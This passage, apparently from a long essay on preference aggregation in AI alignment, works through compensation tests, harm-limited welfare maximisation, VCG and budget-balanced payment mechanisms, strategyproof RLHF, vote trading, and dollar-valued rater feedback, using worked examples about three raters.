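Outside the quasi-linear case, a reform and its reversal can also both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose that one policy gives Adam two loaves and Eve one bottle of wine, while another gives Adam one loaf and Eve two bottles. Each would rather have one of each good than two of the same. After a move to the second policy, Eve could give Adam a bottle, or slightly less, and both would be at least as well off as under the first. After a move back, Adam could compensate Eve in the same way with a loaf.

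To fix this, Scitovsky also required that the reverse move fail the test. Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that economists should compare every distribution reachable under one policy with every distribution reachable under the other. Robin Boadway found in 1974 that when prices differ between two outcomes, the sum of people's gains and losses in money can be positive even though the gainers could not compensate the losers.

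None of this affects the choice between C and D, as long as the raters' utilities are quasi-linear. Whatever payments the raters make to each other, their utilities add up to 0 under C and 1 under D, so even Samuelson's stricter comparison favours D. The test gives consistent results in this case, so the objection to it is about fairness.

### Do gains and losses even out?

A better defence of uncompensated losses considers many decisions together. Suppose the three raters face a long series of choices like the one between C and D, and their preferences, including Ana's strong one, are reassigned among them at random each time. If the developer always maximises the sum, each rater can expect to gain an average of a third of a dollar per decision compared with always choosing the other option, without anyone paying compensation.

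This can take a long time, because the average gain is small compared with the amounts at stake. Each decision changes a person's running total by +10, −6 or −3, with a standard deviation of about 6.9. By the normal approximation, a person still has about a one-in-five chance of being behind after 300 decisions, and less than a one-in-200 chance after 3,000.

*Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency*, an essay on legal rules, doubts that repetition helps at all and argues that the systematic pursuit of the largest total wealth "can make us all worse off". This is impossible if values are fixed and quasi-linear, because every decision then adds to the total, so at least one person must end up ahead. It could happen only where money totals are a less reliable guide, as in Boadway's example.

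The larger problem is that chance doesn't reassign the roles of winner and loser with each decision. Someone who wants hedged answers about medicine may well want them about law and money too, and one reward model scores all of those prompts. A thousand replies may be closer to one decision repeated a thousand times than to a thousand separate decisions. If Ben and Chloe keep the preferences they have in the example, their losses add up. After 300 decisions, Ben is down \$1,800 and Chloe is down \$900, while Ana is up \$3,000.

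This is the problem of the persistent minority, a group that is repeatedly on the losing side. Ben is in this position under the sum, so his losses can't be justified by saying that he will win later. Majority rule would make Ana the persistent loser instead. When preferences are summed, the losers can even be a majority, as they are here, if the people on the other side care enough.

### Maximising the sum with a limit on harm

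A developer could still maximise the sum while limiting how much anyone can lose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out such a rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* and test it on people's recorded choices.

In their model, a query $z$ is a choice between two responses. The vector $\alpha_z$ lists how the responses differ on a fixed set of features, for instance how cautious or how long they are. Person $i$ has a vector $\theta_i$ that says how much they value each feature, so their preference for the first response over the second is $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i$, the sum of the differences multiplied by those values. A deployed model has a vector $\theta$ of the same kind and picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$. Person $i$'s welfare is the average utility they get from its choices, compared with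 picking between the responses by a coin flip:

$$U_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i)\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]=\theta_i\cdot\psi(\theta),\qquad \psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

The vector $\psi$, the model's impact, records how much more or less of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare it to a list of quantities that each person values using their own weights. Each person's welfare is the same under any two models with the same impact, even if the models' parameters differ.

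This makes the developer's problem much simpler because welfare is a linear function of the model's impact, even though it is a complicated function of the model's parameters. The possible impacts, including those that a model can approach without reaching, form a convex set with flat sides. The largest sum always occurs at a corner of this set. On every query, the corresponding model picks the response with the higher weighted total, with no randomness.

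To limit harm, the developer sets a floor $b_i$ for each person and solves

$$\max_\psi\ \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i\cdot\psi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta_i\cdot\psi\ge b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

If some impact meets all the floors, the solution also maximises a sum with weights $w_i+\eta_i$. The extra weight $\eta_i$ is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor. It is also the rate at which the original sum falls as person $i$'s floor rises.

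The choice between D and C is a one-feature case, with impact $p-\tfrac12$. Welfare is now measured against a coin flip between the two policies, so the numbers differ from those measured against C.

| Rule | Chance of D | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | +5 | −3 | −1½ | +½ |
| Largest sum, nobody below −1 | ⅔ | +1⅔ | −1 | −½ | +⅙ |
| Largest sum, nobody below 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
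| Follow a random rater | ⅓ | −1⅔ | +1 | +½ | −⅙ |

With a floor of −1, only Ben needs protection. His weight rises from 1 to 7⁄6, and the weighted gain from D becomes $10-7-3=0$. All the mixtures then tie, and the developer picks the one that leaves Ben exactly at his floor. With a floor of zero, the coin flip is the only option left, because the raters disagree about a single issue and nobody can gain unless someone else loses. When there are many kinds of query, the model can offset Ben's loss on one kind by following his preference on another.

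The coin flip is a debatable baseline. If users already have the cautious policy, a coin flip leaves Ben \$3 worse off on average, so a floor of zero doesn't protect what he has now.

The choice of floor also affects how far the rule depends on comparing people. A floor of zero, or one that limits Ben's loss to a fixed share of the most he could gain, rules out the same options if we double his scale. A common floor of −1 requires a common unit. So does the max-min rule, which is the special case where the floor is set as high as the worst-off person's welfare can go. With any of these floors, we still need units and weights to calculate the sum above them.

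The same method can protect a group if the developer replaces one person's preference vector with the group's weighted total and sets a floor for that total. This is weaker than protecting each member, since one member's gain can offset another's loss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a "public spirit" rule, under which a person accepts a loss if society gains enough. The person's loss times $1-\gamma$ must be no greater than society's gain times $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If we measure society's gain as the average over the three raters and start from the coin flip, Ben accepts a move towards D only if $\gamma$ is at least 18⁄19, because his loss is 18 times the average gain. Another version limits how much everybody else may lose to accommodate one person.

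### What happens with real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the model to four datasets of human choices. In a kidney-allocation study, people chose between two patients using five facts about each, such as years spent waiting and life years gained. In the food-distribution data, 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices between possible recipients. In Moral Machine, a very large survey of trolley problems, people chose between two groups of characters. The Community Alignment dataset contains more than 200,000 comparisons of language-model responses by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 judgments and reduced the responses to 15 features. They fitted a separate preference vector to each person's choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

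On the language-model responses, maximising the sum leaves some annotators worse off than a coin flip would. So do ordinary pooled training and a random dictatorship, a rule that follows the choice of a randomly drawn person. Each annotator's welfare is averaged over all the queries in the data, so for these annotators, losses on some queries outweigh gains on others. The persistent-minority objection predicts this pattern, although the evidence covers one dataset and does not follow anyone over time.

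The harm limit prevents these losses by design. Average welfare falls as the floors get tighter, and a few people account for the drop. When the researchers remove one of them from the data, that person's floor no longer applies and everyone else's welfare rises. The researchers show these results in charts but don't give the drop in average welfare as a percentage.

They do give percentages for the random dictatorship, whose main attraction is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under their assumptions, pooled training has the same effect on welfare as following a randomly drawn labeller on each query. However, a labeller with noisy choices can still gain by exaggerating under pooled training. The table shows how far the random dictatorship falls short of the largest possible sum. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of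 a query, so 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split.

| Choices about | Accuracy in predicting held-out choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly split, and in theory it has no upper limit. In the worst case, which resembles Ana's, a few people care a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not find that structure in their data. In the trolley problems and the language-model responses, people disagree about which features are good or bad. In the kidney and food data, they mostly agree on that but differ over how much each feature matters. Such differences can still lead to a considerable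 loss, since the loss is larger for food distribution than for language-model responses.

The trolley figure is the least reliable. The fitted preferences predict only 60.1% of held-out choices, and their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, is 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from giving every option a 50% chance. Errors in the individual estimates may make people look more divided than they are. Estimates of how much each person's inclusion harms others are also noisy outside the kidney data. Separate estimates from two halves of each person's choices had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys, 0.39 for language-model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. The finding that a few annotators account for most of the harm is therefore more reliable than any claim about which annotators they are.

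The assumption that preferences are linear in the features seems to matter less. When the researchers added squared terms, the welfare a developer would lose by ignoring them ranged from 0.9% for food distribution to 4.0% for language-model responses.

Welfare also means something different in three of these datasets. The people choosing who should receive a kidney were not the patients waiting for one. A decision that overrules a respondent goes against that person's judgment, while the patient who misses out is not counted in the sum and has no floor. The language-model data are closer to the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe, provided the annotators reported what they themselves wanted.

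Someone also has to choose the weights and the floors, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this gives that person power. They point out that pooled training already sets weights implicitly, through who enters the labelling pool. The floors also depend on who is in the pool, since they directly protect only people whose preferences the developer has measured. A user who never labels anything is protected only by a group floor, and only if the raters who represent the group share that user's preferences.

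## Could payments or trades between raters supply the missing transfers?

In principle, a developer could organise the payments that ordinary training leaves out, but would have to learn how many dollars each policy is worth to each rater. Raters who know that their answers determine what they pay or receive have a reason to misstate those values.

### Why compensation encourages exaggeration

Suppose the developer asks Ana, Ben and Chloe how much the direct policy D is worth to them compared with the cautious policy C. The developer picks the policy with the larger reported total. As in the earlier deal, losers then receive their reported loss, gainers pay their reported gain, and everyone gets a third of the surplus. If all three are honest, Ben receives \$6.33.

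If Ben instead claims that D would cost him \$6.90, D still wins by ten cents and he receives \$6.93. Chloe can do the same by claiming a loss of \$3.90. Ana benefits from understating her gain. If she claims that D is worth only \$9.10 to her, she could pay \$9.07 instead of \$9.67. Each of these lies works if the other two are honest. If Ben and Chloe both lie, the reported total for D is −\$0.80, the developer keeps C, and all three lose their share of the gain from D.

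Dropping the payments makes things worse, because if the developer just picks the option with the largest reported total, Ben can claim a loss of \$1,000 without paying anything.

### Charging each rater for their effect on the others

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out a solution in papers published between 1961 and 1973. Let $b_i(x)$ be the value that person $i$ reports for decision $x$, and let $x^*$ be the decision with the largest reported total. Suppose the developer pays each person the total value that everyone else reports for $x^*$. Person $i$ then ends up with

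$$v_i(x^*)+\sum_{j\ne i}b_j(x^*)$$

The developer chooses $x^*$ to maximise $b_i(x)+\sum_{j\ne i}b_j(x)$. If $i$ reports honestly, this sum is what $i$ wants to maximise, so $i$ can't do better with any other report, whatever the others report. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, which makes the scheme strategyproof.

These payments could cost the developer a great deal. But the developer can subtract any amount that doesn't depend on $i$'s own report without changing $i$'s incentives. Clarke's version subtracts the largest total the others could have had if $i$ had not taken part. What remains is a charge, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment:

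$$p_i=\max_x\sum_{j\ne i}b_j(x)-\sum_{j\ne i}b_j(x^*)$$

The charge is never negative, and it equals the loss that $i$'s participation causes the others.

If everyone reports honestly, D wins by \$1. Without Ana, the developer would have kept C, so she pays the \$9 that her participation costs Ben and Chloe. Without Ben, D would still have won by \$7, and without Chloe by \$4, so neither pays. Ana can't lower her charge by understating her stake, because the charge depends only on what Ben and Chloe report. Ben could keep C in place by claiming a loss of more than \$7, but he would then owe \$7 to avoid a loss of \$6.

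Ben and Chloe receive nothing, however. VCG payments are there to make honesty pay, and they do not compensate anyone. The outcome also depends on what happens to Ana's \$9. If the developer destroys it, all three raters would prefer C with a payment of \$2 from Ben to Ana:

| Gain over C without payments | D, with Ana's \$9 destroyed | C, with Ben paying Ana \$2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +2 |
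| Ben | −6 | −2 |
| Chloe | −3 | 0 |
| Total | −8 | 0 |

The comparison doesn't depend on the baseline. If we measure each rater's value from the policy they like less, the two outcomes are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 4, 3). D has the larger total value, but the wasted \$9 outweighs its \$1 advantage. This is why Pareto efficiency requires budget balance as well as the right decision.

If the developer keeps the \$9, no money is wasted, as long as we count the developer as part of the group. But Ben and Chloe are no better off, and the developer now earns money from their disagreement with Ana.

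The money could go to Ben and Chloe, but that would bring back the motive to exaggerate. If they split it equally, each extra dollar of loss that Ben claims adds a dollar to Ana's charge and fifty cents to his own share, as long as D still wins. To keep people honest, a refund must not depend on the recipient's own report. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) searches for refund rules that meet this condition and return as much as possible without ever running a deficit.

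One standard rule refunds each of $n$ people $1/n$ of the smallest total the charges could have raised under any report that person might have made. In the example, it returns nothing. For instance, if Ben had reported preferring D by more than \$3, nobody would have paid anything, so his refund is zero. If the developer knew in advance that Ben and Chloe both preferred C, the rule would return \$1 to Ben and \$1.33 to Chloe. The other \$6.67 would still have to leave the group.

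### Why no refund rule can always balance the budget

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, when people's values can be anything, no strategyproof scheme always picks the decision with the largest total value and also always balances the budget.

The case of two people and two policies shows why. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be their stakes in D over C, so that the developer should pick D when $v_1+v_2$ is positive. Green and Laffont had also shown that a strategyproof scheme which always makes the right decision must use transfers of Groves's form, a result that d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet restate in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979). Each person receives the other's value for the chosen policy, plus an amount that depends only on the other's report. Call these amounts $h_1(v_2)$ and $h_2(v_1)$. The transfers sum to zero only if

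$$S(v_1,v_2)=-h_1(v_2)-h_2(v_1),\qquad S(v_1,v_2)=\max(v_1+v_2,\,0)$$

Let each stake be 1 or −1. If the equation held in all four cases, $S(1,1)+S(-1,-1)$ would equal $S(1,-1)+S(-1,1)$, because both sums contain the same four $h$ terms. But the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no choice of $h_1$ and $h_2$ works. A similar argument, with more cases, covers larger groups.

The problem remains even when values are bounded. In *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, Nath and Sandholm (2019) prove this for schemes that use no randomness and treat all options alike. With three or more options, any such scheme that is strategyproof and balanced must ignore at least one person's values when it makes the decision. They call this person the sink. The sink can safely receive everyone else's charges, because nothing the sink reports affects those charges.

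We can also use a sink when there are only two options, and the result depends heavily on who it is:

| Sink | Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | D | +7 | −3 | −3 |
| Chloe | D | +4 | −6 | +3 |

With Chloe as the sink, Ana pays \$6 because that is Ben's loss, but the money goes to Chloe. This balances the budget and leaves Chloe \$3 better off than under C, while Ben gets no compensation for his loss.

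Nath and Sandholm show that the worst-case loss per person from ignoring a sink shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the group grows. VCG charges can also disappear in large groups. Suppose there are ten people like Ana, ten like Ben and ten like Chloe. D now wins by \$10, and removing any one person wouldn't make C the better choice. Nobody pays anything, so there is no money to waste or refund. If everyone reports honestly, the developer adopts D, and the twenty people who prefer C lose a total of \$90 without compensation. For a model with millions of users, VCG might therefore come close to balancing the budget while providing almost none of the missing transfers.

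*Aggregation* also warns that VCG is vulnerable to collusion and to people who pose as several participants. Ana could avoid her \$9 charge by opening a second account and reporting a stake of \$10 from each. D would then win by \$11, and would still win by \$1 if the developer removed either account, so neither account would owe anything. A developer who collected reports from anonymous users would struggle to prevent this.

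### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

The budget can balance if honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average, assuming that the others are honest, instead of the best choice whatever the others do. Kenneth Arrow and, separately, d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a mechanism that does this in 1979, now called the expected-externality mechanism.

Let $g_i(b_i)$ be the total value that everyone else can expect from the decision when $i$ reports $b_i$. The average is over the values that the others might have. Person $i$'s transfer is

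$$t_i=g_i(b_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}g_j(b_j)$$

Only the first term depends on $i$'s own report. That term plus $i$'s own expected value equals the group's expected total value, so $i$ does best by reporting honestly and letting the developer maximise that total. The transfers sum to zero because the other $n-1$ people split the cost of each $g_j$ equally.

The formula depends on what people believe, so suppose everyone thinks D is equally likely to be worth \$10 or \$4 to Ana, equally likely to cost Ben \$6 or nothing, and certain to cost Chloe \$3. The developer will then pick D unless it is worth \$4 to Ana and costs Ben \$6. If Ana reports \$10, the developer is certain to pick D, and the others' expected total is the average of −9 and −3, which is −6. By the same calculation, the others' expected total is 3.5 for Ben when he reports a loss of \$6, and 4.5 for Chloe.

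| | Value of D over C | Transfer | Net gain over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Ben | −6 | +4.25 | −1.75 |
| Chloe | −3 | +5.75 | +2.75 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The developer makes the right decision and wastes nothing. Ben's payment now covers most but not all of his loss, while Chloe's is nearly twice hers.

Ana might not agree to take part. If she knows only her own stake of \$10, she expects to end up about 13 cents worse off than if the group kept C without payments. With a stake of \$4, she would expect to lose about \$3.63. She would therefore need a fixed payment of about \$3.63 to be sure of joining whatever her stake, but Ben and Chloe could promise her at most about \$2.38 while still expecting to gain. In the model of d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, people have no right to refuse. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller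 have overlapping ranges of possible values, no scheme can be all of efficient, balanced and voluntary.

The mechanism also relies on strong assumptions about beliefs. In its simplest form, it requires that people can infer nothing about others' values from their own. Raters often share a language, a culture or a profession, so someone who hates hedged answers has some reason to think that others do too. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call the condition "very restrictive" and show that a weaker one is enough when the number of possible values is finite, but the developer still has to know the raters' beliefs to calculate the payments. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) allows for a common influence on everyone's values and still finds an efficient, balanced mechanism, but it also shows that efficiency and balance together conflict with even a weak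 requirement of robustness.

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) instead has the organiser announce several payment rules, each of which balances exactly, and leave people uncertain about which one will apply. This seems to move the difficulty from what people believe about each other to how they respond to ambiguity about the rule.

### Payment schemes designed for model training

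*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to training on human feedback. Each rater reports a probability for each possible answer instead of choosing one. In the paper's example of manipulation, one rater favours the first of two answers with 60% probability, while all the others give it 20%. Under an aggregation rule that gives great weight to the lowest probability for each answer, honest reports give the first answer a combined probability of 33%. By reporting 87%, the first rater can raise it to the 60% they actually favour.

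To prevent this, Park and colleagues propose charging each rater a VCG payment, equal to the extra distance that the rater's report creates between the combined opinion and everyone else's. They assume quasi-linear utility, so a rater's utility falls by the distance between their true opinion and the combined one, plus the charge. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company could deduct it from raters' pay. Their experiments test reward models and ways of combining them, but not the charges.

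The utility function doesn't represent how much a rater cares, because each unit of distance lowers everyone's utility by the same amount. If Ben and Chloe hold the same opinion, the scheme treats them as equally harmed when the model departs from it, even though Ben's stake is twice Chloe's. The scheme therefore assumes a common unit rather than inferring it from the payments.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that buy a shared model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider trains the language model to maximise the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, any group whose rewards are all positive but not all equal can gain by understating its reward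 for the response it likes least.

The remedy is a version of the VCG charge that takes the penalty into account. Sun and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. In another, the groups wanted different qualities in a summary. A group could get a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or its disagreement with the other group, but after subtracting the charge, it did best by reporting honestly.

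Calculating the charges exactly requires one extra training run per group, to find out what model the provider would have trained without that group. The provider can save money by using checkpoints from the main run instead, but then honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be each group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, though some charges may become negative.

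Sun and colleagues also prove that their charges leave no honest group with a negative utility. This doesn't protect groups from losing out, because zero is the value of a model that gives the group no reward, not the value of the policy it would otherwise have had. Ben's zero in the outcome (1, 0, 0) would pass the same test, even though D costs him \$6. The scheme also rescales every group's rewards so that they either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. Two groups of equal size therefore count equally even if one barely cares about the result.

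Raters usually compare responses rather than state how much they value each one. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) combines VCG payments with comparison queries and proves that the resulting mechanism is approximately truthful and efficient. It tests the mechanism in a simulated local electricity market, a setting where people are used to paying for what they consume. It lists the lack of budget balance as a limitation.

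Later work has also looked for rules that need no money. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) say that payments are often impractical. They show that under an existing method for maximising the raters' total, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater does this by overstating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. However, with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one under which no rater can gain by lying, achieves at most $1/k$ of the largest possible total in the worst case.

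Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. It makes honesty approximately optimal when the raters have labelled enough data and the model can vary each feature independently. In our example the three stakes are +10, −6 and −3, so the median is −3 and the developer picks C. Ana gains nothing by claiming a stake of \$1,000, but her real stake of \$10 counts no more than a stake of \$1 would. Adding more raters in the same proportions would leave the median at −3, so choosing by the median can approach the largest sum only if the raters' stakes aren't skewed like this.

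| Scheme | Who pays | Does the budget balance? | What losers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Raters, through a tax or lower pay | No, the rule has no refund | Nothing |
| Sun and colleagues | Groups pay the provider | Not among the groups | Nothing |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Nobody | Yes, because no money moves | Nothing |

None of these schemes compensates Ben and Chloe for their losses. Even the schemes that assume raters have quasi-linear utilities use payments only to give them a reason to be honest.

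### Paying for effort

Developers already pay raters, and much research concerns how to pay them well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts for annotators who may save effort by labelling at random. The company checks a sample of each annotator's labels, for example by testing whether they are consistent with one another, and pays more for better results. As the number of checked labels grows, a bonus that rises linearly with measured quality approaches the ideal contract faster than a single bonus for passing a threshold.

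*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes related schemes called peer prediction, which use payments to encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. These payments could make labels more accurate, but, like raters' ordinary pay, they don't depend on which policy results, so they can't serve as compensation.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts and performance tests are infeasible for ordinary anonymous users. Compensating users would be harder still, because the developer would have to identify who lost and measure how much. Even then, the payments would not be a reliable measure of welfare if a dollar matters more to some people than to others.

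### Trading one prompt for another

People who can't pay each other can sometimes exchange favours. Suppose Farah and Gus disagree about how a model should answer both medical and legal questions. Farah values getting her way at 5 on medical questions and 1 on legal questions, while Gus values getting his way at 1 on medical questions and 5 on legal questions.

| Who decides | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
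| Farah on medical, Gus on legal | 5 | 5 |
| A coin flip on each | 3 | 3 |
| Farah on both | 6 | 0 |
| Gus on medical, Farah on legal | 1 | 1 |

If each rater concedes the issue that matters less to them, both get 5 instead of the 3 they would expect from coin flips. A single reward model could implement this trade, because its scores depend on the prompt. But training on the pooled labels wouldn't produce it, because the data would contain one label in each direction for each kind of question. The fitted rewards would therefore be equal, and an evenly split reference policy would stay evenly split.

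Asking Farah and Gus how much each issue matters doesn't work, because both would claim to care deeply about everything. Rules that record only which side each person takes avoid this problem, but they can't identify the trade either. *Aggregation* describes a family of strategyproof rules that decide each issue separately, and notes that they are generally not Pareto efficient. One such rule could produce the last row of the table, where both would gain by swapping issues.

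In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed limiting how often each person can claim a high stake. Suppose Farah and Gus disagree on a long series of prompts. For each rater, getting their way on a prompt is equally likely to be worth 5 or 1, independently of the other prompts and the other rater. Each may declare a high stake on exactly half the prompts. The developer follows whoever declares the higher stake and flips a coin if they are equal. A rater who claims a high stake on a prompt worth 1 has one fewer claim for the prompts worth 5. With enough prompts, each rater's average approaches 2 per prompt, compared with 1.5 from coin flips. The method requires the developer to know how often high stakes occur, and the stakes must be independent from one prompt to the next.

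Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, need less information. People get one vote per decision but can save votes and cast several on a later decision. With two votes each, Farah would use both on medical questions and Gus would use both on legal ones.

Under quadratic voting, casting $v$ votes on an issue takes $v^2$ credits, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last. Someone who thinks every vote has the same small chance of being decisive will buy votes in proportion to their stake. With 26 credits, Farah would cast 5 votes on medical questions and 1 on legal ones. In a version with real money, the organiser returns the revenue to the voters in equal shares. The refund balances the budget, but a voter's share doesn't depend on how much that voter lost.

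Artificial credits measure how much Farah cares about one issue compared with another, but not how much she cares compared with Gus. If her stakes were 50 and 10 instead of 5 and 1, she would cast the same votes. Giving everyone the same number of credits is a choice about how to weight people.

Trades also transfer utility less freely than money does. If Farah and Gus each have a utility of 5, Farah can gain 1 by taking over the legal questions as well, but Gus then loses 5. If they could exchange money or another shared good at a constant value, Gus could give up exactly 1 for each 1 that Farah gained, and every efficient outcome would have a total of 10. Without such a good, the outcome where Farah decides everything is also efficient, even though its total is only 6. More varied prompts would offer more rates of exchange, but they could transfer utility one for one only on prompts that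 matter equally to both.

Some raters have nothing to trade. If Ana cares about directness 10/6 times as much as Ben cares about caution on every prompt, they can't exchange concessions in a way that leaves them both better off. A persistent minority whose members care equally about every issue is in the same position.

Developers could try rationing with the grading scales they already have. For example, they could limit each rater to marking "much better" on a quarter of the pairs, then give those labels more weight. Developers would have to keep the grades instead of reducing them to binary labels, and raters would have to judge the importance of each pair against others they hadn't yet seen.

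Reward models trained on such rationed judgments are hard to find in the literature. Sun and colleagues analyse each prompt separately, and Park and colleagues calculate a separate charge for each question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends collecting richer feedback and using rules that are harder to manipulate, which is compatible with this approach. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the closest existing method, a harm limit that lets gains on some queries offset losses on others. But the developer arranges these trades, using estimated preferences and taking people's choices at face value.

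## What goes wrong when a dollar matters more to some raters than to others?

If every rater has quasi-linear utility, a developer can get a common unit by asking raters what each improvement is worth to them in dollars. The answers are harder to interpret when a dollar matters more to some raters than to others.

### Asking raters for prices

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters for dollar amounts to solve a problem that arises even with one person. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, model B has better spelling on another, and the two are otherwise the same. The record of which response won shows one win for each model. Someone who cares more about medicine and someone who cares more about spelling would leave identical records, but they want different models. A training method that uses only these records must give both people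 the same model. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no method using only such ordinal data can pick the best available model for every possible preference.

Their raters chose the better response and then entered the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Some instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Five raters judged over 25,000 pairs, and reported that naming an amount took them roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. If $a_i$ is the amount for pair $i$, the reward model minimises

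$$\sum_i\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})-a_i\big)^2$$

The experiments use the corresponding version of direct preference optimisation, and compare it with the ordinary version trained on choices alone. On held-out pairs, the squared error in predicting the raters' amounts was 55.92% lower. The test favours the new method, since it learned from such amounts and the ordinary version never saw any. Other tests are more informative:

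| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model that the rater prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row comes from 401 small trials in which two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred as a whole. It is the most direct evidence that dollar amounts help settle one person's trade-offs. In the other rows, the model trained on amounts is somewhat less accurate on style but does better where raters would pay more. The Arena-Hard gain is about 55% in relative terms, but both models lose nearly every comparison.

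Whitfill and Slocum target the developer's own preference, not a sum of different people's interests, and they say explicitly that they are not solving a problem of social choice. They assume quasi-linear utility and use stated amounts that nobody has to pay, on the grounds that experiments have found stated and paid amounts to be broadly similar. The raters earned about \$15 an hour, and bonuses for agreeing with one another gave them some reason to guess the usual answer instead of reporting their own. This may suit a developer who treats the five raters as five measurements of one thing, but it makes the amounts a doubtful record of what each rater personally has at stake.

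### The same gain at two prices

Suppose that a rater with $m$ dollars has utility $\ln(m)$ under the cautious policy C and $\ln(m)+k$ under the direct policy D. Each extra dollar then adds less to utility than the one before. The most the rater would pay for D is the amount $p$ that solves $\ln(m-p)+k=\ln(m)$, so

$$p=m\,(1-e^{-k})$$

With $k=0.01$, a rater with \$1,000 would pay \$9.95 and a rater with \$100,000 would pay \$995. If we add up dollars, the richer rater counts as much as a hundred of the poorer ones.

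Calling this the same gain in utility already compares the two people, because their preferences show only that each would give up about 1% of what they own. Reading the dollar total as welfare also compares them, because it implicitly gives an extra dollar the same social value whoever receives it, as *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) points out.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. If our two raters have the same values of $k$ on every pair, the richer rater's amounts are 100 times as large, and so is their standard deviation. Dividing therefore removes the effect of wealth completely.

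The rescaling also removes differences in how much people care. Where the first rater would pay \$9.95, someone with \$1,000 who cares ten times as much about everything would pay about \$95, and someone with \$10,000 who cares no more than the first rater would pay \$99.50. It treats these two people almost identically and gives neither more weight than the first rater.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the rescaling by citing a theorem that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the preference it represents. But the theorem concerns a single preference. Five raters have five constants, and changing just one can reverse the result, as doubling Ben's scale did. Suppose that the stakes of Ana, Ben and Chloe in the choice between D and C are each one standard deviation of that rater's amounts. Rescaling turns their +10, −6 and −3 into +1, −1 and −1, and the sum becomes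 a majority vote, which C wins. Ana would count for more only if she cared more about this choice than about most other choices.

The result also depends on which pairs each rater sees. No two raters judged the same pair in Whitfill and Slocum's training data. A rater whose batch contained many serious errors would therefore have a larger standard deviation, and each of that rater's dollars would count for less.

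### When the efficient policy depends on who holds the money

So far, wealth has affected only how we interpret the total. It can also change which policy is efficient.

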